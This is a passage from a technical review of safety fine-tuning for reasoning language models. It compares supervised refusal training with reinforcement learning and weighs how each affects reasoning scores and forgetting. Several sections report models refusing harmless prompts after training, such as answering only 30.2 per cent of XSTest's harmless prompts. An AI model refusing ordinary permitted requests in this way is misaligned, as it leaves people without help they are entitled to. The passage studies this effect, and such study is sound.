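Rephrasing the training traces recovered about three quarters of the reasoning ability lost with DirectRefusal but only a fifth of that lost with STAR-1. Safety scores stayed above 96 per cent. This is good evidence that the text of the traces affects how much reasoning ability is lost. It is weaker evidence that style in particular is responsible, because rephrasing also replaced DirectRefusal's single repeated sentence with more varied text, and STAR-1, whose traces were already varied, gained the least.

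Other results are evidence against style as the main cause. In the study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, training on short traces written by GPT-4o lowered reasoning scores by about a point, and safety examples from Gemini and Claude barely changed the scores of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When Jia and colleagues retested STAR-1 against reinforcement learning, its safety benefit was larger in a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but this does not show that the model lost less reasoning ability.

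The size of the updates may also explain some of the difference. Xie and colleagues used the same high learning rate as the original experiment, $5\times10^{-5}$, and their model lost 17.1 points after training on STAR-1. Wang, Tu and colleagues used $10^{-5}$, and their models lost at most 3.0. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues varied the learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$ worked best, while higher rates markedly reduced reasoning ability and, oddly, also made the model less safe. The models differ between these studies, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

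The testing method may also exaggerate the losses. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for each response and found that the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 19.2 per cent of MATH-500. Wang, Tu and colleagues report 65.2 per cent for the same model. A scoring procedure that misses so many correct answers could also make a change in format look like a loss of ability.

DirectRefusal has been less destructive on other models. When In and colleagues retested it on the DeepSeek family, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 16.8 points, mostly in programming, but the 32-billion-parameter model lost only 0.3. On MATH-500 the larger model lost 4.8 points, compared with 42.8 for s1.1-32B.

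It may even be possible to keep the one-line refusals and change only the method of training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

With $d = k = 4{,}000$ and $r = 16$, the addition has 128,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in $W$. This limits the kinds of change that training can make. With a simple direct-refusal dataset, LoRA made models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to the original. When Xie and colleagues combined LoRA with a compressed version of the model, training on the original DirectRefusal text left all three refusal scores unchanged, so it probably had almost no effect. Training on the rephrased text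 raised average safety from 38.3 to 98.7 per cent with no loss of reasoning.

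## A direct comparison of imitation and reward on the same prompts

The supervised studies differ in their models, data and learning rates, and most have no reinforcement-learning run for comparison. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia and colleagues trained models with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning made the models moderately safer than supervised training did. The models trained with reinforcement learning also reasoned slightly better, except on one test, where the supervised models did better.

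### The set-up

The prompts came from STAR-1, the set of 1,000 harmful requests with filtered responses from DeepSeek-R1. In supervised training, the models learned to copy those responses. In reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues kept only the prompts, and each model wrote its own responses.

They ran the full set of tests on two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B (with thinking on). They tested a third, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, only on AttaQ. Granite combines the usual transformer design with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones.

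The reward came from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million pairs of responses, using the standard preference formula. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models favour the better response, it scored 96.7 per cent for safety and 66.2 per cent for following precise instructions. It is a general preference model, so it does not reward refusal as such, and a refusal that offers other help may score higher than a curt one. Jia and colleagues gave it the reasoning trace and the answer together, so a harmful trace could lower the reward even if the answer was a refusal.

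### What REINFORCE++ adds to REINFORCE

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends plain REINFORCE with a KL penalty, a baseline taken from the whole batch, and PPO's clipping. Like GRPO, the method needs no value model.

The calculation begins with the reward for the full response and subtracts the KL penalties from the current token onwards:

$$A_t = R(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

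An early token therefore carries the penalties for everything that follows it, while the last token carries only its own. The trainer then compares each value with all the others in the batch, which often holds 1,024 or more:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}.$$

These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective.

GRPO computes the average and standard deviation of the rewards separately for each prompt, while REINFORCE++ computes them over the whole batch. Suppose a batch has two prompts with eight rollouts each, and safe rollouts get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. All eight rollouts are safe for the first prompt, and six are safe for the second. In GRPO, the first prompt provides no training signal because its rewards are identical. In REINFORCE++, ignoring the KL penalty, the batch average is 14/16 = 0.875 and the standard deviation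 is 0.331. Every safe rollout gets an advantage of +0.38, including those for the first prompt, and each unsafe one gets −2.65.

The batch-wide standard deviation also helps when rewards are graded scores. Eight nearly identical refusals might differ by a hundredth of a point, and GRPO would turn those differences into advantages as large as those from meaningful differences.

However, a preference model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not share a zero point. One refusal might score 5 and an equally good refusal of another request only 2, and REINFORCE++ would treat the first as better. This adds noise to the updates but does not bias their average. Hu and colleagues offer a second version that first subtracts the average score for each prompt. Jia and colleagues do not mention this step.

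To test for overfitting, Hu and colleagues trained models on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The GRPO model solved 95.0 per cent of those problems and none from AIME 2025, while the REINFORCE++ model solved 71.0 and 2.5 per cent. Neither generalised well from single attempts, but with 16 attempts per problem the REINFORCE++ model reached 40.0 per cent on the new problems, against 0.4 per cent for GRPO. In a separate test on general chat, REINFORCE++ matched GRPO's score while moving less far from the reference model. Both results are encouraging for safety training on only 1,000 prompts, which aims to preserve the model's other abilities.

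### The results

Jia and colleagues also used two other supervised datasets for training, SafeChain and R2D-R1, and tried contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. AttaQ scores and AIR-Bench refusal rates run from 0 to 1, and the reasoning scores are percentages.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
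|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.53 | 86.80 | 39.64 | 29.38 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.48 | 91.05 | 42.60 | 28.64 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 |
| Preference pairs, CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.85 | 90.75 | 41.67 | 27.86 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 |
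| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.83 | 91.70 | 60.05 | 36.04 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.01 | 95.00 | 67.60 | 39.06 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 |
| Preference pairs, CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.54 | 95.55 | 68.33 | 42.29 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 |

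Reinforcement learning gave the highest safety scores for both models. It beat supervised training on STAR-1 by 0.07 on AIR-Bench for each model, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ. For Qwen3-8B, CPO scored almost as high on safety but lost about six points on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024.

The choice of supervised data mattered more than the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning. On AIR-Bench, the 7B model scored 0.34 higher after training on STAR-1 than after training on SafeChain. Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

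Some AttaQ questions may have been in the training data. AttaQ is one of the 18 sources from which Wang, Tu and colleagues collected prompts for STAR-1. They removed training prompts that resembled their own test questions, but AttaQ was not one of their tests. Any overlap could inflate the gains over the original models, though it should help both training methods.

The other feature is AttaQ's scoring, which uses a preference model to rate helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, which introduced AttaQ. A policy trained to score well with one preference model might have an advantage with another. This probably does not explain the overall result, because reinforcement learning had its larger lead on AIR-Bench, which counts refusals.

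### How much the reasoning scores mean

The 7B model averaged 54.5 on the four reasoning tests before safety training, 54.5 after supervised training on STAR-1 and 55.9 after reinforcement learning. The corresponding averages for Qwen3-8B were 67.7, 68.1 and 68.5. Jia and colleagues conclude that supervised training often harms reasoning. Training on SafeChain and R2D-R1 did lower the averages, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, but training on STAR-1 did not lower the average for either model.

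Reinforcement learning did not always score higher than supervised training. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B fell from 59.53 to 58.33 per cent with reinforcement learning and rose to 59.79 with supervised training. The test has 198 questions, so the drop amounts to two or three of them. That is weak evidence of harm, and most of the gains are equally weak evidence of improvement.

The largest gain is on AIME 2024, where the 7B model improved from 46.30 to 49.53 per cent. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the original 7B model on this test across ten random seeds. Jia and colleagues follow DeepSeek's procedure, which averages 64 runs, and the decimals in their AIME scores fit that number. Averaging 64 runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points, so luck in sampling is unlikely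 to explain the gain. However, 3.2 points is only about one problem out of 30. Jia and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and another run or another set of problems might give a different result.

Test conditions also affect the scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the original 7B model at 52.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 39.0 per cent on AIME 2025, both higher than the scores Jia and colleagues obtained after reinforcement learning. Changing the hardware alone shifted this model's AIME 2024 result by up to 6 per cent.

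There is also reason to doubt that safety training improved the model's mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several versions of a smaller DeepSeek model that developers had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics itself, and most showed no significant improvement. Rewards for handling harmful requests are unlikely to improve mathematics more. A safer conclusion is that REINFORCE++ caused no clear loss of reasoning in these two models. Even this may not hold for other algorithms, since plain GRPO reduced reasoning ability in a later comparison.

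### Refusing too much

Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. All the STAR-1 prompts are harmful and cautious answers score higher on both safety benchmarks, so neither the training nor the tests would show whether a model refuses too much.

AIR-Bench is particularly vulnerable to this problem. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,694 prompts and uses GPT-4o to grade the responses. A refusal earns 1, an ambiguous response 0.5 and a helpful response 0, even if it includes a warning. The benchmark score is the share of responses that earn 1.

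Some of the prompts are not obviously harmful. One gives a bank client's income, debts and credit score and asks whether he qualifies for a loan. Other categories cover medical and legal advice. Zeng and colleagues found that models were least likely to refuse in areas like these, and they acknowledge that refusing everything may be too cautious. Part of the rise from 0.26 to 0.66 could therefore come from refusing ordinary professional questions.

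Other studies have measured over-refusal after supervised training on STAR-1, and their results vary widely. Wang, Tu and colleagues found a rate of 31.1 per cent. *STAR-S* (2026), which proposes another safety training method, tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. Training on STAR-1 raised the model's average over-refusal rate only from 12.9 to 15.0 per cent. There is no equivalent figure for the models that Jia and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

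The general reward model may have limited the problem by favouring helpful refusals. Jia and colleagues print one sample response, to a user who wants to do something bad to a classmate without hurting her badly. The trained model declines and suggests talking to a friend or counsellor. That reply is reasonable, but training included no harmless prompts, so the model was never directly rewarded for answering one.

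### Why STAR-1 helped Granite so little

Supervised training on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score of the 7B DeepSeek model by 0.39, but Granite's by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suspected that the data suited DeepSeek models because DeepSeek-R1 had written it. They checked this with Min-K% Prob, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. For a response $y$, let $S$ be the $K$ per cent of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. In the form that Jia and colleagues use, the score is

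$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A low score means that even the least expected tokens were fairly predictable.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) devised the measure in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* to test whether a text was in a model's pretraining data. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, so their version used the least likely 20 per cent of tokens. Given one passage from the pretraining data and one from outside it, the measure would correctly pick out the first about 72 per cent of the time.

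Jia and colleagues used 60 per cent of the tokens and found lower scores for the DeepSeek model than for Granite. They describe this as stronger memorisation, but the DeepSeek model cannot have memorised STAR-1, because it came out before the dataset existed. The lower scores more plausibly reflect familiarity with DeepSeek-R1's style, as expected for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The comparison is also imprecise because the two models split text into tokens differently, which affects the average per token.

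Even if the style was more familiar to the DeepSeek model, its safety may have improved more than Granite's because it began with a lower AttaQ score and had more room to improve. Qwen3-8B also began high, at 0.73, and gained only 0.05 from supervised training. Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern, with gains of 0.41 for the DeepSeek model, 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and a little over 0.05 for Granite. Since reinforcement learning used none of DeepSeek-R1's responses, a mismatch in style cannot explain its smaller gains. Still, its gain for Granite was more than twice that of supervised training, which fits the view that rewards transfer better between model families. A firmer test would compare models that start equally safe, or train Granite on a version of STAR-1 rewritten in Granite's style.

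### Uncertainty at words such as "wait"

Jia and colleagues also looked for a change in how the models reason. They drew on *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which measured token entropy across more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model gave nearly all the probability to one option. Entropy was high at a small number of tokens, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could take a new direction. Making the model's choices less random at these tokens lowered its scores, and making them somewhat more random raised them.

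For their own test, Jia and colleagues took reasoning traces from the original 7B model and fed the same text to the original, supervised and reinforcement-learning versions. They recorded the entropy at "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". Using the same text ensures that differences come from the models, not from what each happened to write. The averages are in bits:

| Version of the 7B model | AttaQ (harmful requests) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
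|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.09 | 3.00 |

An entropy of 3 bits is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On the mathematics problems, the original model's entropy was equivalent to 8.7 choices, the supervised version's to 6.6 and the reinforcement-learning version's to 8.0. On harmful requests, all three were close to one choice. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning stops unsafe exploration while preserving the exploration needed for mathematics.

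The part of this conclusion about mathematics fits poorly with their own scores. They link the supervised version's lower entropy to worse reasoning. Its entropy fell by 0.39 bits, yet it scored 46.88 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above the original model's 46.30.

The evidence on harmful requests is also indirect. The original model already had near-zero entropy at these words, yet it was by far the least safe of the three, so low entropy alone does not make a model safe. Low entropy can mean a high probability of refusing or of carrying on. The test also used traces from the original model, and a model might never generate those passages after safety training. A more direct test of the explanation would count how often each version turns towards refusal after "wait" in its own traces.

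### What else differed between the two methods

Reinforcement learning drew on more outside information than supervised training, although both used the same prompts. Supervised training used 1,000 written responses, while reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Jia and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as data-efficient because it needs no high-quality reference responses, but the reward model still needs high-quality data. Liu and colleagues found that adding millions of unfiltered pairs barely improved their reward model and that human checking was crucial.

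The supervised baseline may also have been too weak. Jia and colleagues trained it for five passes with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, or about 20 updates. Wang, Tu and colleagues made 40 updates at twice that learning rate. More training might have narrowed the gap in safety, but perhaps also weakened reasoning. For reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues report 500 "episodes" but give no learning rate, KL coefficient or number of rollouts per prompt, which makes it hard to compare the amount of training or repeat the experiment exactly.

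The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. The study also did not use targeted attacks. AIR-Bench includes prompts in unusual dialects and prompts that appeal to expert authority, but nobody adapted these to the models under test. A model that refuses such prompts might still comply after an attacker repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak.

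Finally, the supervised models trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, while the reinforcement-learning models trained on their own responses, with a KL penalty that kept them near their starting point. Either the use of their own responses or the KL penalty could have preserved reasoning ability, independently of the reward. Separating the effects would require a supervised run on safe responses the model itself had generated.

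## Whether the gain comes from the reward or from the model's own outputs

When Jia and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, they changed both whether a reward was used and where the responses came from. Other experiments vary the two separately.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied what models forget when they learn something new. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The supervised responses came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

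They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested older abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. As the models improved on the new task, their scores on these older abilities hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised training, most steeply for the models trained on mathematics. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why its models forgot less.

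Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Training a language model hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the main evidence comes from a small image classifier. It first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. One supervised version always used the label 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, while another picked 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning could settle on any correct labels. Forgetting was measured as the drop in accuracy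 on the clothing pictures.

The results for all these methods fell on a single curve. KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

In another run, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling closest to what the starting network already predicted, and trained a network to copy it. Forgetting depended on the solution the training reached, and training on a suitable dataset could reach the same solution as training with a reward.

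### Why a model's own responses keep it close

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a harmful request. It complies with probability 0.60, refuses with an explanation with probability 0.36, and gives a curt fixed refusal with probability 0.04. Both refusals earn a reward of 1. The model can become perfectly safe on this prompt in many ways, some of which move it further from its original distribution $p$ than others. The last column gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ for each trained model $q$.

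| Model | Complies | Explained refusal | Fixed refusal | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Own responses, unsafe ones discarded | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Copies a dataset with both refusals equally | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| Copies a dataset of fixed refusals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.22 |

Discarding the unsafe responses leaves the two refusals in their original ratio of nine to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding failures in this way always gives the fully rewarded distribution closest to the starting model and that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the closest such policy the model can represent. In effect, each training step discards the failures and moves the model towards the responses that remain. A supervised dataset need not reflect the starting model's outputs, so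 training on it can move the model towards a response it would almost never have written.

Neural networks do not meet the conditions of the proof, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. In that direction, a model that never complies is infinitely far from one that sometimes does. The ranking in this example stays the same if each trained model keeps a one per cent chance of any response it would otherwise drop. The distances are then about 2.1, 2.2 and 3.6.

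### Negative examples and the KL penalty

To test whether it matters that GRPO also pushes down the probability of bad responses, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Ignores wrong responses | Pushes wrong responses down |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The amount of forgetting depended on the source of the responses, not on the use of negative examples. 1–0 Reinforce gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which makes it equivalent to supervised training on correct answers the model has just generated. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, even though it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

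Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and their tests of older abilities included two sets of safety prompts. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. When they removed the advantage calculation, which left plain REINFORCE, forgetting stayed low but the models learned less. On the arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, and lost nothing elsewhere with either. With supervised training on responses from a 70-billion-parameter model, it gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 elsewhere. The low forgetting with REINFORCE may be partly due to how little the models learned.

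However, Chen and colleagues found that training on the starting model's own responses is not enough to prevent losses on other tasks. They sampled answers once, kept the correct ones and trained on them. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned general knowledge this way lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 11.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers and 0.5 with GRPO. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the loss.

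This result also fits poorly with the KL explanation. The model trained on its own answers forgot more than the one trained on the larger model's answers, even though it had moved only a third as far from the starting model (a KL divergence of 3.0 against 9.2). Across all the runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so distance from the starting model is a useful but imperfect guide to forgetting.

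### ThinkSafe: the model writes its own refusals

A drawback of using a model's own responses for safety training is that many of them are unsafe. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) assume that a reasoning model can usually recognise a harmful request even when it complies, and that a simple instruction will bring out this ability. Their method has four steps.

1. For each harmful prompt in SafeChain, they put an instruction in front saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. They call this refusal steering.
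2. For each harmless prompt, the model responds as usual.
3. A guard model, Llama-Guard-3, classifies every response, and they discard the unsafe ones.
4. They remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses with LoRA.

The model generates the data only once, before training, and there is no reward beyond the guard's yes or no.

Lee and colleagues justify the method with the same idea as in the three-response example. If the starting model's responses pass the filter with probability $\alpha$, any target distribution $r$ made up only of accepted responses satisfies

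$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\ln\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}^{+}),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $p_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ is the same model with rejected responses removed. In the example $\alpha$ is 0.40, so every safe model has to pay a distance of 0.92. The dataset of fixed refusals adds another 2.30. Steering adds some distance too, because the instruction may favour some refusals over others. Lee and colleagues derive a limit on this extra distance, but the limit is small only if the instruction raises the probability of all accepted responses by similar factors.

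### ThinkSafe against reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample new responses throughout training, GRPO and on-policy self-distillation. The GRPO reward was the guard model's estimated probability that a response is safe, plus a reward for correct formatting. On-policy self-distillation has no reward. The model responds to the plain prompt, and a frozen copy is given the same response with the refusal instruction in front of the prompt. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each token towards the copy's.

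The failure rate below is the average of four percentages: the share of answers that were harmful on each of StrongReject, WildJailbreak and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests), and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that were refused. All rows are for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Failure rate | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
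| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe had a clearly lower failure rate than GRPO and took about one-seventh of the time, including data generation. It scored 1.7 points lower on reasoning, but the version with the KL term closed nearly all of that gap.

The comparison is not quite fair to GRPO. ThinkSafe and self-distillation both used an instruction that told the model which prompts were harmful, while GRPO depended on refusals appearing by chance among eight rollouts. GRPO also ran with ThinkSafe's optimiser settings, which may not have suited it. Lee and colleagues made the comparison on only one very small model and did not repeat it on a larger one, where refusals might be easier to find.

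They did test ThinkSafe itself on larger models:

| Model | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 3.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7 | 5.6 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

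None of these models lost more than half a point in reasoning score, and none refused more than 4.4 per cent of harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B's gain in reasoning is probably not real, though. It comes mostly from GPQA, where every safety method in the comparison, including DirectRefusal, raised the score by 7 to 11 points.

The DeepSeek models remained much less safe, perhaps because they were less able to refuse to begin with. Training the 8-billion-parameter one on STAR-1 gave a lower failure rate, 13.6, but reduced its reasoning score by 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantage of self-generated data grows with model size, but they did not test STAR-1 on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, although it was often the strongest alternative on safety.

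### How much the author of the text matters

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters each write safety data with the same steering, then trained each model on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own responses. Qwen may have copied some weaknesses from the DeepSeek model, which reasons less well. That can't explain the whole drop, though, because a fall of that size would leave Qwen at about 42 per cent, well below the DeepSeek model's 54.

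Still, training on unfamiliar text does not always harm reasoning. Lee and colleagues measured each dataset's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity was 1.55 for ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 for STAR-1. Yet the model scored 65.0 on reasoning after training on STAR-1 and 64.4 after training on ThinkSafe's data.

Training a model on its own outputs can also harm its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B's own refusals and changed nothing else, the model's reasoning score after training fell from 77.2 to 57.8.

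ThinkSafe's good results seem to conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues that a single batch of the starting model's own answers causes heavy forgetting. Either of two differences might explain this. ThinkSafe's training was gentler, with LoRA and a tenth of the learning rate that Chen and colleagues used for their smallest models. Its data also includes the model's ordinary responses to thousands of harmless prompts, which train the model on what it could already do.

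Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA and compared three methods on matched data: self-distillation on fresh responses, self-distillation on fixed responses, and copying from an outside teacher. Fresh responses gave the best balance of safety and reasoning at all five model sizes, without a reward. The largest gains were 8.85 points for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. The updates were concentrated on early tokens, where the model commits to complying or refusing. *EOPSA* (2026) reports a similar concentration, with about 80 per cent of the training signal in about 8 per cent of the tokens. It also finds that the frozen copy's corrections become unreliable once a response has begun badly.

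### Rewriting outside data in the model's own words

Distribution-grounded refinement, the rephrasing method of Xie and colleagues, falls between copying another model and training on the model's own responses, because only the wording is the model's own. On s1.1-32B, the model from the original safety-tax experiment, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0 per cent, while training on the rephrased version lowered it to 60.1. The model trained on the rephrased version gave fewer safe responses on WildJailbreak, 82.0 per cent compared with 91.6 after ordinary training.

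Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rephrased examples in a set of 600 from DirectRefusal. As the share rose from none to all, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent, and its responses to MATH-500 problems became more similar to those of the original model. Xie and colleagues conclude that the shift away from the model's own distribution causes the loss of reasoning ability.

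The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The similarity scores come from mathematics responses, and a model that stops its solution after one line will both differ from the original model and get the answer wrong. The runs may also be noisy, since 600 unmodified examples gave an accuracy of 16.4 per cent in a separate experiment, not 29.0.

They also found that training on ten examples from STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses from 38.3 to 98.2 per cent. But the model then answered only 30.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, having answered all of them before. A model that can already refuse needs little training to do it more often, but training it to refuse only harmful requests is harder.

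### Reinforcement learning with no reward for safety

If training a model on its own responses preserves its existing behavior, reinforcement learning on mathematics should leave its safety intact. Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They used 1,418 unsafe prompts to compare six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, with no rewards for safety, with the models they started from. They also tested two models that other groups had produced by supervised training on long reasoning traces.

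On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average score fell by 0.02 after reinforcement learning and rose by 0.83 after supervised training. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points with reinforcement learning and rose by 25 with supervised training.

The averages combine quite different cases. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts in the largest test set.

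| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, programming | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
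| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The large safety improvements were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few safeguards to begin with. The three models built on Instruct versions, which had some safety training, all became slightly less safe on these prompts, and the change in the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance. Reinforcement learning reduced safety much less than supervised training did, but the subtitle's claim that it "maintains safety guardrails" is a little too strong.

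The supervised models had also learned far more. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent, while the supervised versions reached 60.0 and 53.3 per cent. The model trained with reinforcement learning had barely changed, so it had little opportunity to forget. A fair comparison would match the models on ability gained, as Shenfeld and colleagues did.

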